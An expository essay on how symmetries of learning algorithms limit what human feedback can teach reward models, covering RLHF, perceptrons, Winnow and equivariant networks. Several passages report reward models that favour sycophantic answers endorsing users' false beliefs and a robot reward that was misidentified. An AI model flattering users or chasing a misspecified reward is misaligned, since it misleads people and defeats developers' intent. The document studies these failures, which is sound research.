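# What symmetries of learning imply about identifying intended values from human feedback

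## How a symmetry can stop feedback from separating two targets

A symmetry of a learning algorithm is a transformation of the training data that changes the algorithm's output only in the matching way. For instance, if all the inputs are rotated, a rotation-symmetric algorithm returns the same function, rotated. Symmetry matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers rarely write those intentions down as a formula and instead fit a function to human judgements. Suppose that the intended function and an unintended one are transformed copies of each other. A symmetric algorithm then cannot favour the intended one until the data include a judgement that distinguishes the two, which raises the question of whether symmetry sets a minimum on the amount of human feedback that alignment needs.

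The target is the function the designer wants learned, such as a classifier or a scoring rule that expresses intended values. The learner is the whole training procedure, treated as one map from data to a learned function. It includes the network's architecture, its random initial weights, the optimiser that adjusts them and any penalty on large weights. Changing any of these parts can change the learner's symmetries.

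### Learning from comparisons

Much of the feedback that shapes language models consists of preference comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. People often find such a choice much easier than writing an ideal response.

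Developers then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and if y scores 2 higher, the probability is about 0.88. Liu and colleagues point out that when the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, fitting the reward model amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Developers next train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, so errors in the reward model lead to errors in the language model's behaviour.

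### Groups, orbits and equivariant learners

A group is a set of reversible transformations closed under composition, meaning that performing one and then another gives a transformation that is also in the set. The rotations of a space form a group, and so do the permutations of a list of features. The orbit of a target is the set of targets that the group's transformations can turn it into. For example, if the group is all permutations of 100 features, the orbit of the target "score responses by feature 1" has 100 members, one for each feature.

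Let S be a set of labelled examples and g a transformation in the group. Write gS for the dataset in which g has moved every input and the labels have stayed as they were. A learner A is equivariant under the group if, for every dataset S and every g,

A(gS)∘g = A(S), in distribution.

Applying the same transformation to the training inputs and the test input does not change the predictions. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses this definition; older papers use "invariant" for the same property. The definition includes the words "in distribution" because training involves chance. The two sides need not agree on every run, but every outcome must have the same probability on both.

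Ordinary training has this property more often than one might guess. Li and colleagues explain why by imagining two people who solve the same linear regression by gradient descent, one of whom records the data in rotated axes. If their starting weights differ only by that rotation, so do their weights after every step, and they make the same predictions. Independent Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, so rotating them does not change their distribution. The argument extends to a fully connected network (one in which every neuron receives every output of the layer below) because it applies to each neuron of the first layer. The symmetry group depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent from a Gaussian start is equivariant under all rotations and reflections, but Adam and AdaGrad rescale each coordinate separately, so they are equivariant only under permutations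 and sign flips of the coordinates.

An equivariant architecture is different from an equivariant learner. Its output transforms with its input at every setting of the weights, even before training. Group-equivariant convolutional networks, the family from which *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) takes its test model, have this property by construction. A fully connected network does not, since rotating its input while holding the weights fixed generally changes the output. Yet training a fully connected network by stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights gives an equivariant learner, which is why Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) warn against confusing the two in *On the non-universality of deep learning*. If an architecture forces equal outputs at x and gx, no data will let the network represent a target that differs between them, whereas an equivariant learner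 built on a fully connected network can represent that target and lacks only the data to single it out.

### The basic lemma

Suppose A is equivariant under g, and g leaves the labelled data unchanged, so that gS = S. Then for every input x, the learner's predictions at x and gx have the same distribution. If the target takes different values at the two points, the learner's average accuracy on the pair is at most one half. The condition gS = S holds when g leaves every training input unchanged. It also holds when g swaps inputs that have the same label, provided the learner's output does not depend on the order of its examples.

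The proof starts from equivariance, which gives A(S) = A(gS)∘g in distribution. Since gS = S, A(S) and A(S)∘g have the same distribution, so A(S)(x) and A(S)(gx) do too. If the correct answers at x and gx are a and b, with a ≠ b, then the chance of being right at x is P[A(S)(x) = a], and the chance of being right at gx is P[A(S)(gx) = b] = P[A(S)(x) = b]. A single prediction cannot be both a and b, so the two chances add up to at most 1, and their average is at most one half.

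The argument doesn't depend on the size of S. The lemma bounds an average over the randomness of training, so a single run may well get both points right. But with only two possible labels, a run is exactly as likely to get both points wrong. Li and colleagues call the technique "direct coupling" and apply it to networks that are equivariant under permutations. For a typical small training set, they find a permutation that leaves the training inputs unchanged but changes the correct label of the test input.

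### Helpfulness and pleasing the rater

Suppose each response has two features, h for how much it helps and p for how much it pleases the rater. Let the reward model be r = w_h·h + w_p·p, and let the target be r = h. Swapping the two features turns the target into r = p, so the orbit under the swap consists of the intended target and an unintended one. Suppose also that in every comparison collected, the preferred response scores higher by the same amount on both features, for example, by 1 on each or by 3 on each. The swap then leaves every comparison unchanged. The lemma applies to any learner that treats the two features alike.

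In gradient descent, a comparison in which one response leads by δ on both helpfulness and pleasing adds the same amount to w_h as to w_p, so weights that begin equal stay equal. On a test pair where one response leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on pleasing, the gap in score is then w_h − w_p = 0, and the model gives each response a probability of one half. Random starting weights do not help, because training leaves w_h − w_p unchanged and its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. The model does no better on average when the conflicts are uneven. With equal positive weights, it rightly prefers a response that leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on pleasing, but wrongly rejects one that leads by 1 and trails by 2. Its average score on conflicts stays at one half however many comparisons it trains on.

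A single comparison that pits the two features against each other breaks the tie. Suppose the rater chooses a response that leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on pleasing. Starting from equal weights, one gradient step raises w_h and lowers w_p by the same amount, and no later comparison of the (δ, δ) type can close the gap. The model then ranks responses correctly whenever one leads on helpfulness by as much as it trails on pleasing. It still has not learned the target exactly. It prefers a response that is 1 more helpful and 2 less pleasing only if w_h is more than twice w_p, which may take further training or more comparisons that separate the features. All of this depends on the rater choosing the more helpful response in the comparison that broke the tie.

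A designer could also have started training with w_h above w_p. The model would then have ranked the balanced conflicts correctly without any separating comparison, but the knowledge would have come from the designer, because the (δ, δ) comparisons contain no information about w_h − w_p. For a developer with a fixed budget, what the comparisons contrast can therefore matter more than how many there are.

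Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reach a similar conclusion about flattery without assuming a symmetry. When a user states a false belief, some responses endorse it and others correct it. Only comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting response can shift the relative reward of the two groups, however many comparisons are made within each group. They generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting responses for each test prompt and scored them with existing reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing responses scored higher on average.

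Real comparisons are not as perfectly tied as those in the example. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far each response in three human preference datasets validates the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the preferred response was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The preferred response is therefore quite often not the more agreeable one, so these datasets don't have an exact swap symmetry between being preferred and being agreeable. Their problem is more local. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is least warranted, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, so some of the comparisons that could separate the two features favour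 the wrong response.

Imperfect correlation has a milder effect than the lemma describes, but it still matters. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) trained reward models on data in which they controlled the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following, then tested them on examples where the correlation was negative. Accuracy on those examples fell from 64.5% when the training correlation was zero to 57.8% when it was 0.9. On fresh examples resembling the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that this loss is statistical. Unlimited data would in principle remove it, whereas no amount of data separates perfectly correlated factors. In a second experiment, labellers who cared about helpfulness saw only one type of prompt, and labellers who cared about harmlessness saw only the other. When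 this pairing was reversed in testing, all three reward models scored just below 55%, close to the chance-level accuracy in the two-feature example.

This problem can occur even with a large dataset and a good test score. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports on reward models for simulated robots, trained on 52,326 comparisons per task. In a task where a robot arm must reach a point, the reward model classified 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet the arm trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 82.7% for an arm trained on the true reward. In a feeding task, the model learned to reward a small signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute distance. The two agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it did in nearly all the recorded movements. The robot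 trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Held-out comparisons from the same source could hardly expose the mistake, because nearly all of them also showed approaches from the front.

### Counting answers

The lemma covers data that never break a symmetry. When the data break it a little at a time, a different argument gives a minimum number of answers needed. Since n yes-or-no answers form at most 2^n patterns, a learner without randomness can return at most 2^n different functions for a given set of questions. Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not raise that number. If two targets disagree on more than twice the error the designer will tolerate, no single function can be close enough to both. Call such targets clearly distinct. To be sure of identifying any one of D clearly distinct targets, the learner needs 2^n ≥ D, or at least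 log₂ D answers. Li and colleagues use a version, due to Benedek and Itai, that allows a probability δ of failure and lowers the bound only slightly, to log₂ D + log₂(1 − δ).

A learner's sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which it reaches a stated error with a stated probability. For an equivariant learner, this number must be large enough to pick one member out of the target's whole orbit, even if the designer has just one target h in mind. To see why, suppose that the learner succeeds on h, and that g does not change the distribution of inputs. Training data for the transformed target h∘g label each input x with h(gx). Applying g to every input turns them into ordinary training data for h, on which the learner succeeds by assumption. By equivariance, it also succeeds on h∘g. The learner can therefore learn every member of the orbit with the same number of examples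 as it needs for h.

The minimum number of answers needed depends on the size of the orbit. Picking out the one feature in 1,000 that counts requires at least 10 answers, which is very few. If each of 1,000 features may count for or against a response, there are 2^1000 sign patterns. Many of these are too similar to count as clearly distinct, but the number of clearly distinct patterns still grows exponentially with the number of features, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of features. Rotations have even larger orbits, and they underlie the results on the perceptron and on neural networks. In every case log₂ D is a lower bound on the number of answers, which well-chosen questions may approach. Questions with the same answer under both targets don't help separate them, as the million comparisons above illustrate.

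### Three things called symmetry

Writers on this subject use "symmetry" for three properties that can occur separately. One is the symmetry of the learner, a property of the training procedure expressed by the equation A(gS)∘g = A(S). Engineers can remove it by changing the initial weights, the optimiser or the encoding of the inputs. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) proves that fully connected networks trained by noisy gradient descent cannot efficiently learn an erratic function from number theory. He notes that the proof's assumptions are not hard to break, for example by using a transformer with learned embeddings. Escaping a symmetry bound does not guarantee that a learner will succeed, however, and Pozdnyakov still expects that transformer to fail.

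An invariance of the feedback is a change to the target that leaves every possible answer unchanged. Bradley–Terry comparisons depend only on differences in score, so adding a constant to all rewards does not affect them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the same is true of adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt. These changes are harmless for ranking responses to the same prompt, but other reward functions that no comparison can separate may differ in ways that matter more. The ambiguity in the two-feature example came from the particular comparisons collected, and one new comparison resolved it, so it was not due to an invariance.

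An input distribution is symmetric under g if gx is as probable as x, as Gaussian inputs are under rotation. The step from one target to its whole orbit relied on this property. Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data typically lack it, so their bounds may not apply, and they leave approximately invariant distributions as an open problem. The basic lemma requires only that g leave the training data unchanged, not that the input distribution be symmetric.

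There are three competing views on whether symmetry sets a lower bound on the feedback needed to identify intended values. The first is that the learner's symmetry sets a minimum number of examples, so a designer must either supply them or build in knowledge of the target. The second is that the real limit lies in the feedback, because if two targets agree on every judgement a person could give, no number of judgements can separate them, whatever the learner. The third is that practical ambiguity has little to do with exact symmetry and comes from correlated features, narrow data and the accidents of training. Much depends on whether bounds for labelled examples also hold for preference comparisons, and whether pretrained models still have the symmetries that the proofs assume.

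## Why rotation-invariant learners such as the perceptron need many examples

The argument that a learner's symmetry affects how many examples it needs starts with linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. The classic example is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. If its weights start at zero, its learning rule is equivariant under rotations, and this symmetry makes it need many examples when only a few of its inputs matter. An older and more famous symmetry theorem about perceptrons concerns a different limit.

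### The group invariance theorem

Minsky and Papert (1967) proved the theorem in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* and built much of their book *Perceptrons* (1969) on it. Their perceptron takes as input a figure, which is a set of black points on a finite grid. It runs simple yes-or-no tests on the figure, gives each test a weight, and outputs yes if the weighted total exceeds a threshold. A typical test is a mask, which returns 1 if every point in some fixed set is black. The order of a property is the smallest k for which some perceptron can compute the property from tests that each depend on at most k points.

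Let G be a finite group of permutations of the grid points. Suppose that applying a permutation in G to a figure never changes whether it has the property, and that applying one to a test in the family gives another test in the family. The theorem is that if a perceptron built from these tests can compute the property, it can do so with equal weights on all tests in the same orbit. *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (Bruce and Easdown, 1992) restates the theorem with the added condition that the family contain a constant test, whose weight can stand in for the threshold.

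The proof averages the weighted totals over the group G. Suppose the weights α_φ work, so that Σ α_φ φ(X) is positive exactly when the figure X has the property. Since gX has the property whenever X does, Σ α_φ φ(gX) is positive for every g in G or for none. The average of these totals over G is therefore also positive exactly when X has the property. In this average, the weight of each test is the mean of the original weights over its orbit.

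Minsky and Papert start with two points and the property "both points have the same colour". If each test looks at one point, averaging over swapping the points makes the two weights equal to a common value γ. The answer then depends on whether γt − θ is positive, where t is the number of black points and θ is the threshold. It would have to be positive at t = 0 and t = 2 but not at t = 1, which is impossible because it is linear in t.

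Parity, the property of having an odd number of black points, works the same way on a grid of n points. Every permutation of the points preserves it, so all masks of the same size can have the same weight. A figure with t black points satisfies "t choose j" of the masks of size j, which is a polynomial of degree j in t. If no mask covers more than K points, the weighted total is a polynomial in t of degree at most K. It must be positive at every odd t and not positive at every even t from 0 to n. After subtracting a tiny constant to remove exact zeros, it changes sign n times, so K is at least n and at least one mask must cover the whole grid.

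This is a limit on what a perceptron can represent, not on how many labels it needs. If every test misses at least one point, no setting of the weights computes parity, so even correct labels for all 2^n figures will not help. The symmetry in the theorem also belongs to the target and the family of tests, whereas the lemma about tied data concerned the symmetry of the training procedure. Minsky and Papert regarded the learning question as largely answered, because the perceptron's rule was known to find suitable weights whenever they exist. They note that a related impossibility proof in the book involves neither "learning" nor probability theory. According to *Reading Perceptrons*, Liu's (2023) guide to the mathematics, only chapters 11 and 12 cover learning.

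One of Minsky and Papert's calculations is more closely related to learning. A perceptron that recognises parity by a safe margin needs a weight larger than 2^n on the mask that covers the grid. They infer that training would take at least 2^n presentations of the all-black figure. This is the number of training steps, and presentations after the first give no new information about the figure's label.

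### The perceptron and Winnow

Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, counted the mistakes a learner makes over a sequence of examples. For each example, the learner sees an input x of N features, each 0 or 1, predicts a label, and is then always told the correct one. The aim is to make few mistakes. The target is a disjunction of k features, which gives the label 1 when at least one of them is present. A reviewer who flags a response if it contains any of k particular faults, and ignores its other features, is applying such a rule.

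Both algorithms keep a weight for each feature and predict 1 if the weights of the features present add up to at least a threshold. Both change their weights only after a mistake. With y for the correct label, ŷ for the prediction and η for a positive learning rate, the updates are

Perceptron: w_i ← w_i + η(y − ŷ)x_i

Winnow: w_i ← w_i · exp(η(y − ŷ)x_i).

The perceptron updates its weights by adding or subtracting a constant, while Winnow multiplies or divides them by a constant. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced Winnow and proved that its mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For a disjunction of k out of N features, the bound is O(k log N) mistakes.

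The logarithm comes from the limit on how often a relevant feature's weight can double. In one version of Winnow, every weight starts at 1 and the threshold is N. Winnow doubles the weights of the features present when it wrongly predicts 0, and halves them when it wrongly predicts 1. An input has the label 1 exactly when it contains a relevant feature, so each wrong 0 doubles at least one relevant weight, and relevant weights never halve. A relevant weight that reaches N forces the correct prediction by itself, so it can double only about log₂ N times, and the k relevant features allow roughly k log₂ N wrong 0s. Each wrong 0 adds less than N to the sum of all the weights, while each wrong 1 removes at least N/2. The sum starts at N and stays positive, so there can't be many more than twice as many wrong 1s as wrong 0s.

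### Weights confined to the span of the examples

Kivinen and colleagues call a linear learner additive if its weights before trial t have the form

w_t = w_1 + Σ_{j<t} a_{t,j} x_j,

where w_1 is the starting vector and the a_{t,j} are any numbers at all. The perceptron is additive, since it only ever adds multiples of inputs to its weights. So are much more elaborate methods, because the learner may store all its examples and choose every coefficient afresh on each trial. Winnow is not additive. Suppose it starts from weights (1, 1, 1) and wrongly predicts 0 on the input (1, 1, 0) and then on (1, 0, 1). Doubling takes the weights to (4, 2, 2). The change is (3, 1, 1), and no combination of the two inputs equals it.

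Any linear learner that is equivariant under rotations and reflections must be additive, with a starting vector of zero. To prove this, let A be the reflection that fixes every vector in the span of the examples seen so far (the set of all their weighted sums) and reverses every direction perpendicular to it. A does not move any training input, so by the basic lemma the learner must make the same prediction at x and at Ax. Suppose the weight vector had a nonzero part u perpendicular to the span. For a large enough number c, the input cu would score above the threshold and its mirror image −cu would score below it. The two predictions would differ, so u must be zero.

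After t examples, then, such a learner can only reach weight vectors in a space of at most t dimensions. *Leaving the Span* (Warmuth and Vishwanathan, 2005) shows how restrictive this is using a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Each of the n rows is an input, each column is a feature, and one column supplies the labels. The rows are perpendicular to each other, so any weight vector that is a weighted sum of the rows already seen gives every new row a score of zero. After k rows, the learner's average squared error over the whole table is at least 1 − k/n. Even after seeing half the rows, it has an average error of at least 1/2, although the target is a single feature and the labels contain no noise.

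Kernel methods first map the inputs into a space with more dimensions. Warmuth and Vishwanathan prove that, for squared error, no such mapping lowers the average error over the n possible targets if the weights are still combinations of the mapped examples. They leave open whether a corresponding result holds for predictions that pass through a threshold.

### Forcing the mistakes

Kivinen and colleagues use the same table against learners that do apply a threshold. An adversary turns each row into two candidate inputs, one containing the features where the row has +1 and the other those where it has −1. The two candidates have equal dot products with every input from earlier rows. An additive learner updates its weights by adding multiples of those earlier inputs, so its updates change both candidates' scores by the same amount. Which candidate scores higher depends only on the starting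 weights.

If the target is a single feature, exactly one of the two candidates contains it and has the label 1. Suppose the starting weights rank that candidate no higher than the other. Then the adversary can force a mistake. If the learner's threshold is low enough for it to label both candidates 1, the adversary shows the one whose label is 0. Otherwise the learner gives the label 0 to the candidate containing the target, and the adversary shows that one. For any starting weights, the adversary can pick a target feature from the table such that the candidate containing it ranks no higher than the other in at least half of the rows. The adversary forces the other k − 1 mistakes with k − 1 extra features, showing each one alone and declaring it relevant or irrelevant, whichever makes the prediction wrong.

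The total is (N + k − 1)/2 mistakes for any additive learner when N has the form 2^d + k − 1. *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow*, an earlier technical report by Kivinen and Warmuth (1995), gave (N − k + 1)/2. If the weights start at zero, the two candidates in every pair start tied, so the adversary can force a mistake on every row, for a total of N. Rotation-invariant linear learners have to start at zero, so the larger total of N mistakes applies to them.

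The bound is close to the best possible for additive learners. Winnow becomes additive if, before each prediction, its weights are projected onto the span of the inputs seen so far. The projected learner can disagree with Winnow only on an input outside that span, and this happens at most N times because each such input adds a dimension. It therefore makes at most N more mistakes than Winnow, or N + O(k log N) in total. The basic perceptron does worse, since an adversary can force it into 2k(N − k + 1) mistakes on another sequence. Rotation invariance thus accounts for about N of these mistakes in the worst case, and the perceptron's update rule accounts for the rest.

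If inputs are drawn at random from the adversary's table, a bound on mistakes also gives a bound on sample size. Kivinen and colleagues note that an additive learner trained on any part of the table would still be wrong on about half of the rest, so the number of examples needed for a small error also grows in proportion to N.

They also ran both algorithms on random inputs with no adversary. With 20 relevant features, increasing the total number of features from 200 to 400 had very little effect on Winnow over 6,000 trials but a much larger effect on the perceptron. When half of the features were relevant, the perceptron made fewer mistakes than Winnow, partly because perceptrons do well on sparse inputs. To keep the two labels equally common, they made each feature rarer as the number of relevant features rose, so inputs in this second experiment contained fewer than two features on average.

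### One relevant feature among n

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) extended the argument from linear learners to all rotation-invariant ones. These include the perceptron, fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights, support vector machines with most kernels, and logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

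Ng's Theorem 4.3 concerns very simple targets, where the label is 1 if the first feature is at least some value t and 0 otherwise. For any rotation-invariant learner, any error ε below 1/8 and any failure probability below 1/100, some problem of this kind requires the learner to see on the order of n/ε examples, where n is the number of features.

The proof starts from a standard result about linear classifiers in n dimensions. For every learner, there is some distribution of inputs and some linear target on which it needs on the order of n/ε examples. This target may depend on all n features, but rotating the whole problem can align its weight vector with the first axis, so that the rotated target depends only on the first feature. A rotation-invariant learner needs the same number of examples for both problems. For such a learner, a target with one relevant feature can therefore require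 as many examples as the hardest linear target.

Replacing the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, breaks the symmetry. Rotating the weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares stays at 1, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours weight vectors that lie along an axis. Ng proves that if some classifier with r relevant features and bounded weights predicts well, L1-regularised logistic regression can nearly match it with a number of examples that grows logarithmically with n and polynomially with r and the other quantities.

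In his experiment, inputs came from a normal distribution, one feature determined the odds of each label, and both methods trained on 100 examples. As the number of features rose to 1,000, the error under L1 regularisation stayed low, while the error under L2 quickly approached one half, the error rate of random guessing. The pattern was similar with three relevant features and with 200 training examples.

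### How far the bounds reach

These are worst-case theorems. Ng's guarantees that a hard distribution of inputs exists for each learner, but a developer's data may look nothing like it. However, Warmuth and Vishwanathan find that a random table of +1s and −1s is, with high probability, nearly as hard as a Hadamard table, and Ng's inputs were ordinary Gaussian noise. Ng also explains why support vector machines often succeed with huge numbers of features. Their performance depends on the margin, the gap between the two classes, relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant features hurt performance by increasing the spread, so adding more of them does little harm if they vary little.

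A helpful teacher can remove the need for many examples. Suppose the target is the first of 1,000 features, and a perceptron with zero weights, a learning rate of 1 and a threshold of one half sees an input containing only this feature. It wrongly predicts 0, adds the input to its weights, and then classifies every input correctly. One example can suffice here because the target lies in its span. Likewise, in the earlier two-feature case, one separating comparison identified the target, which no number of tied comparisons could do. But the teacher has to know which feature matters and be able to show it in isolation, and real responses seldom differ in only one respect.

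The gap also depends on k, the number of relevant features out of N. Kivinen and colleagues quote a tuning of Winnow that makes at most 3.9k ln N + 1.6 mistakes on noise-free data when k is below N/e, or about 37% of the features. The table compares this bound with the N mistakes that an adversary can force on a rotation-invariant linear learner.

| Relevant features (k) | Features in total (N) | Mistakes an adversary can force on a rotation-invariant linear learner | Guaranteed maximum for Winnow |
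|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 20 | 1,043 | 1,043 | 543 |
| 40 | 1,063 | 1,063 | 1,088 |

The ratio is more than 36 to 1 with one relevant feature and less than 2 to 1 with 20. With 40, the guarantee no longer implies any advantage for Winnow, although Winnow may do better than its guarantee.

Winnow's advantage comes from treating the given coordinates as special. It starts all its weights equal and updates them by the same rule, so it is still equivariant under permutations of the features. By the counting argument, it therefore needs at least log₂ N answers to single out one of N features, and it comes within a constant factor of that. Shrinking the symmetry group from rotations to permutations reduces the number of answers needed from about N to about log N, but only if the target is simple in the coordinates that the learner receives. Kivinen and colleagues note that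 when the target may be any linear classifier over N binary features, Winnow and the perceptron can both make exponentially many mistakes, while some methods based on linear programming make only polynomially many.

The span argument no longer applies once the examples span the whole space. But when labels are noisy, rotation-invariant learners still do worse than others on sparse targets, as *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) shows for linear regression and *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) shows for logistic regression.

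### What "few relevant features" would mean for values

Applying these results to intended values requires specifying the features. Suppose a developer describes each response by 1,000 measured properties, and the intended scoring rule depends on five of them, such as whether the response is true and whether it follows the instructions. A rotation-invariant learner could then need thousands of examples, whereas a learner that favours sparse weights could need far fewer.

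But the same rule can be sparse in one description and dense in another. Suppose the 1,000 properties were word counts. No handful of words makes a response truthful, so a scoring rule based on truth would at best be a complicated function of many counts, and Winnow's bound would not help. Littlestone had two situations in mind when he assumed that few features matter. In one, feature detectors supply many features, and no one knows which will be useful. In the other, the learner builds each new concept from a few in its existing library. A library with an entry for "deceptive" would make many rules about honesty sparse, but whoever compiled it would already have specified much of the target. Minsky and Papert made the general point in 1969, writing that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

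In another of Ng's experiments, every feature carried some information but each mattered half as much as the one before, and L1 regularisation still did clearly better as the number of features grew. Values in which a few considerations dominate and many others matter slightly could therefore behave like sparse ones. If values instead weigh hundreds of considerations about equally, any learner would need many examples, so rotation invariance would be only a small disadvantage. Kivinen and colleagues left the question of where real problems fall between these extremes to empirical study, and their theorems cannot show where human values fall.

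## What equivariant training costs neural networks

A neural network can represent far more functions than a perceptron, but that does not free it from the kind of bounds that apply to linear learners. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate one by setting some connections to zero and making others equal, so comparing what the two networks can represent cannot show that one needs more examples than the other. Li and colleagues therefore treat the network and its training procedure as a single learner. Gradient descent from random weights does not favor the convolutional arrangement, and they prove that on some tasks the number of examples a fully connected network trained this way needs grows with the square of the number of features. Ng's bound for linear targets grows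 only in proportion to that number.

### Why gradient descent preserves rotations

Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, so that the first layer computes Wx from an input x, and let Z be all the later weights. As in the regression example with rotated axes, compare two training runs. The first uses the original inputs and starts with weights W and Z. The second uses inputs rotated by R and starts with WR⁻¹ and Z. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) shows by induction that the weights of the two runs stay related in this way throughout training.

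At the start, the second network's first layer computes WR⁻¹Rx = Wx. Its later layers therefore receive the same numbers as those of the first network, so the two networks make the same predictions and errors.

For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ. The vector δ measures how the loss responds to each neuron's weighted total, and it depends on the input only through Wx, so it is the same in both runs. In the second run the gradient is δ(Rx)ᵀ = δxᵀRᵀ. Since R is a rotation, Rᵀ = R⁻¹, so the second gradient is the first multiplied on the right by R⁻¹, just as the second set of weights is. Subtracting the same multiple of the gradient from the weights in each run preserves this relation, and Z changes identically in both runs. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so after training the second network gives the same output at Rx as the first gives at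 x.

The second run used specially chosen starting weights, but Gaussian initialisation makes this unnecessary because WR⁻¹ then has the same distribution as W. An ordinary run on the rotated data therefore has the same distribution of outcomes as the matched run, which is the equation A(gS)∘g = A(S). This holds for any network depth, any width and any starting values of the later weights.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to other groups through three conditions. For every transformation of the inputs, some change of the weights must cancel it. The update rule must take matched weights to matched weights. And the starting distribution must be the same before and after the change of weights. Their table gives examples of training choices that satisfy the conditions for a fully connected network:

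| | Sign flips | Permutations | Rotations and reflections | All invertible linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdaGrad, Adam | AdaGrad, Adam | Stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum | Newton's method |
| Starting weights of the first layer | Any distribution symmetric about zero | Independent draws from one distribution | Independent Gaussian draws | All zero |
| Regulariser | Any ℓp norm | Any ℓp norm | ℓ2 norm | None |

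A learner has the symmetry at the top of a column only if all three of its choices respect it. Stochastic gradient descent respects rotations and reflections, and so also permutations and sign flips, which are special cases of them. Adding an L1 penalty leaves only permutations and sign flips. Adam does not respect rotations in general, because it rescales each coordinate separately, and rescaling before a rotation gives a different result from rescaling afterwards.

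Other architectures have different symmetry groups. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that skip connections, which carry the input past a layer, reduce the symmetry of a fully connected network to permutations. A transformer that starts from independent random weights and has no information about word order is equivariant under permutations of its tokens.

### An easy rule that rotation hides

Suppose each input has a single nonzero coordinate, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. Adding up the coordinates gives the right label every time. But Li and colleagues show that when inputs have d coordinates, any rotation-equivariant learner trained on fewer than d/2 random examples has an expected error of at least 1/4.

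Two sets of vectors with the same dot products are rotations or reflections of each other, so a rotation-equivariant learner's prediction on a new input can depend on the inputs only through their dot products. With d coordinates and fewer than d/2 examples, there is at least a 50% chance that the new input's nonzero coordinate appears nowhere in the training data. Its dot product with every training input is then zero, whether the coordinate is +1 or −1. The learner's prediction has the same distribution in both cases, so it is wrong half the time. With 1,000 coordinates and 499 examples, the error is at least 25%.

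A learner that used one shared weight for all the coordinates would need only one example. A convolution shares weights across positions, which builds in the assumption that evidence about one coordinate is evidence about the others. The rotation-equivariant learner has to learn each coordinate's weight separately.

### From one target to its orbit

If the group leaves the input distribution unchanged, an equivariant learner that succeeds on one target must succeed on the target's whole orbit. Li and colleagues prove that the converse also holds for groups such as the rotations. They start with the best learner for the orbit, which need not be equivariant. They apply a random rotation to the training data, run the learner, and undo the rotation in the function it returns. This procedure is rotation-equivariant and needs no more examples than the original learner. When success is measured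 by expected error, the best equivariant learner therefore needs exactly as many examples for a single target as the best unrestricted learner needs for the target's orbit.

In the main example, each input has 2d Gaussian coordinates, and the label is positive when the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the last d. Rotating this target can produce the sign of aᵀUb, where a and b are the first and second halves of the input and U is any d-by-d orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection). U has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, or 4,950 when d is 100. The number of clearly distinct targets in the orbit grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so by the counting argument the number of labels needed grows in proportion to d².

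A convolutional network can learn the same target from a number of examples that does not depend on d. The network in the proof squares its inputs, sums each half, and learns how to weight the two sums. Its designer already knew that the target depends only on those sums, so the comparison measures how many fewer examples a network needs when that knowledge is built in.

The theorem leaves the constant in front of d² unspecified, but a related result gives usable numbers. In that result, the target is a weighted sum of the squares of d Gaussian inputs, with unknown weights, and the learner is trained on the target's exact value instead of its sign. The orbit then consists of every quadratic function, including those with a separate coefficient for each pair of inputs. To reach a relative squared error of 10% with 100 inputs, a rotation-equivariant learner needs more than 4,500 examples, while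 a suitable convolutional network needs about 100. The rotation-equivariant learner needs the extra examples to rule out interactions between features, even though the target has none.

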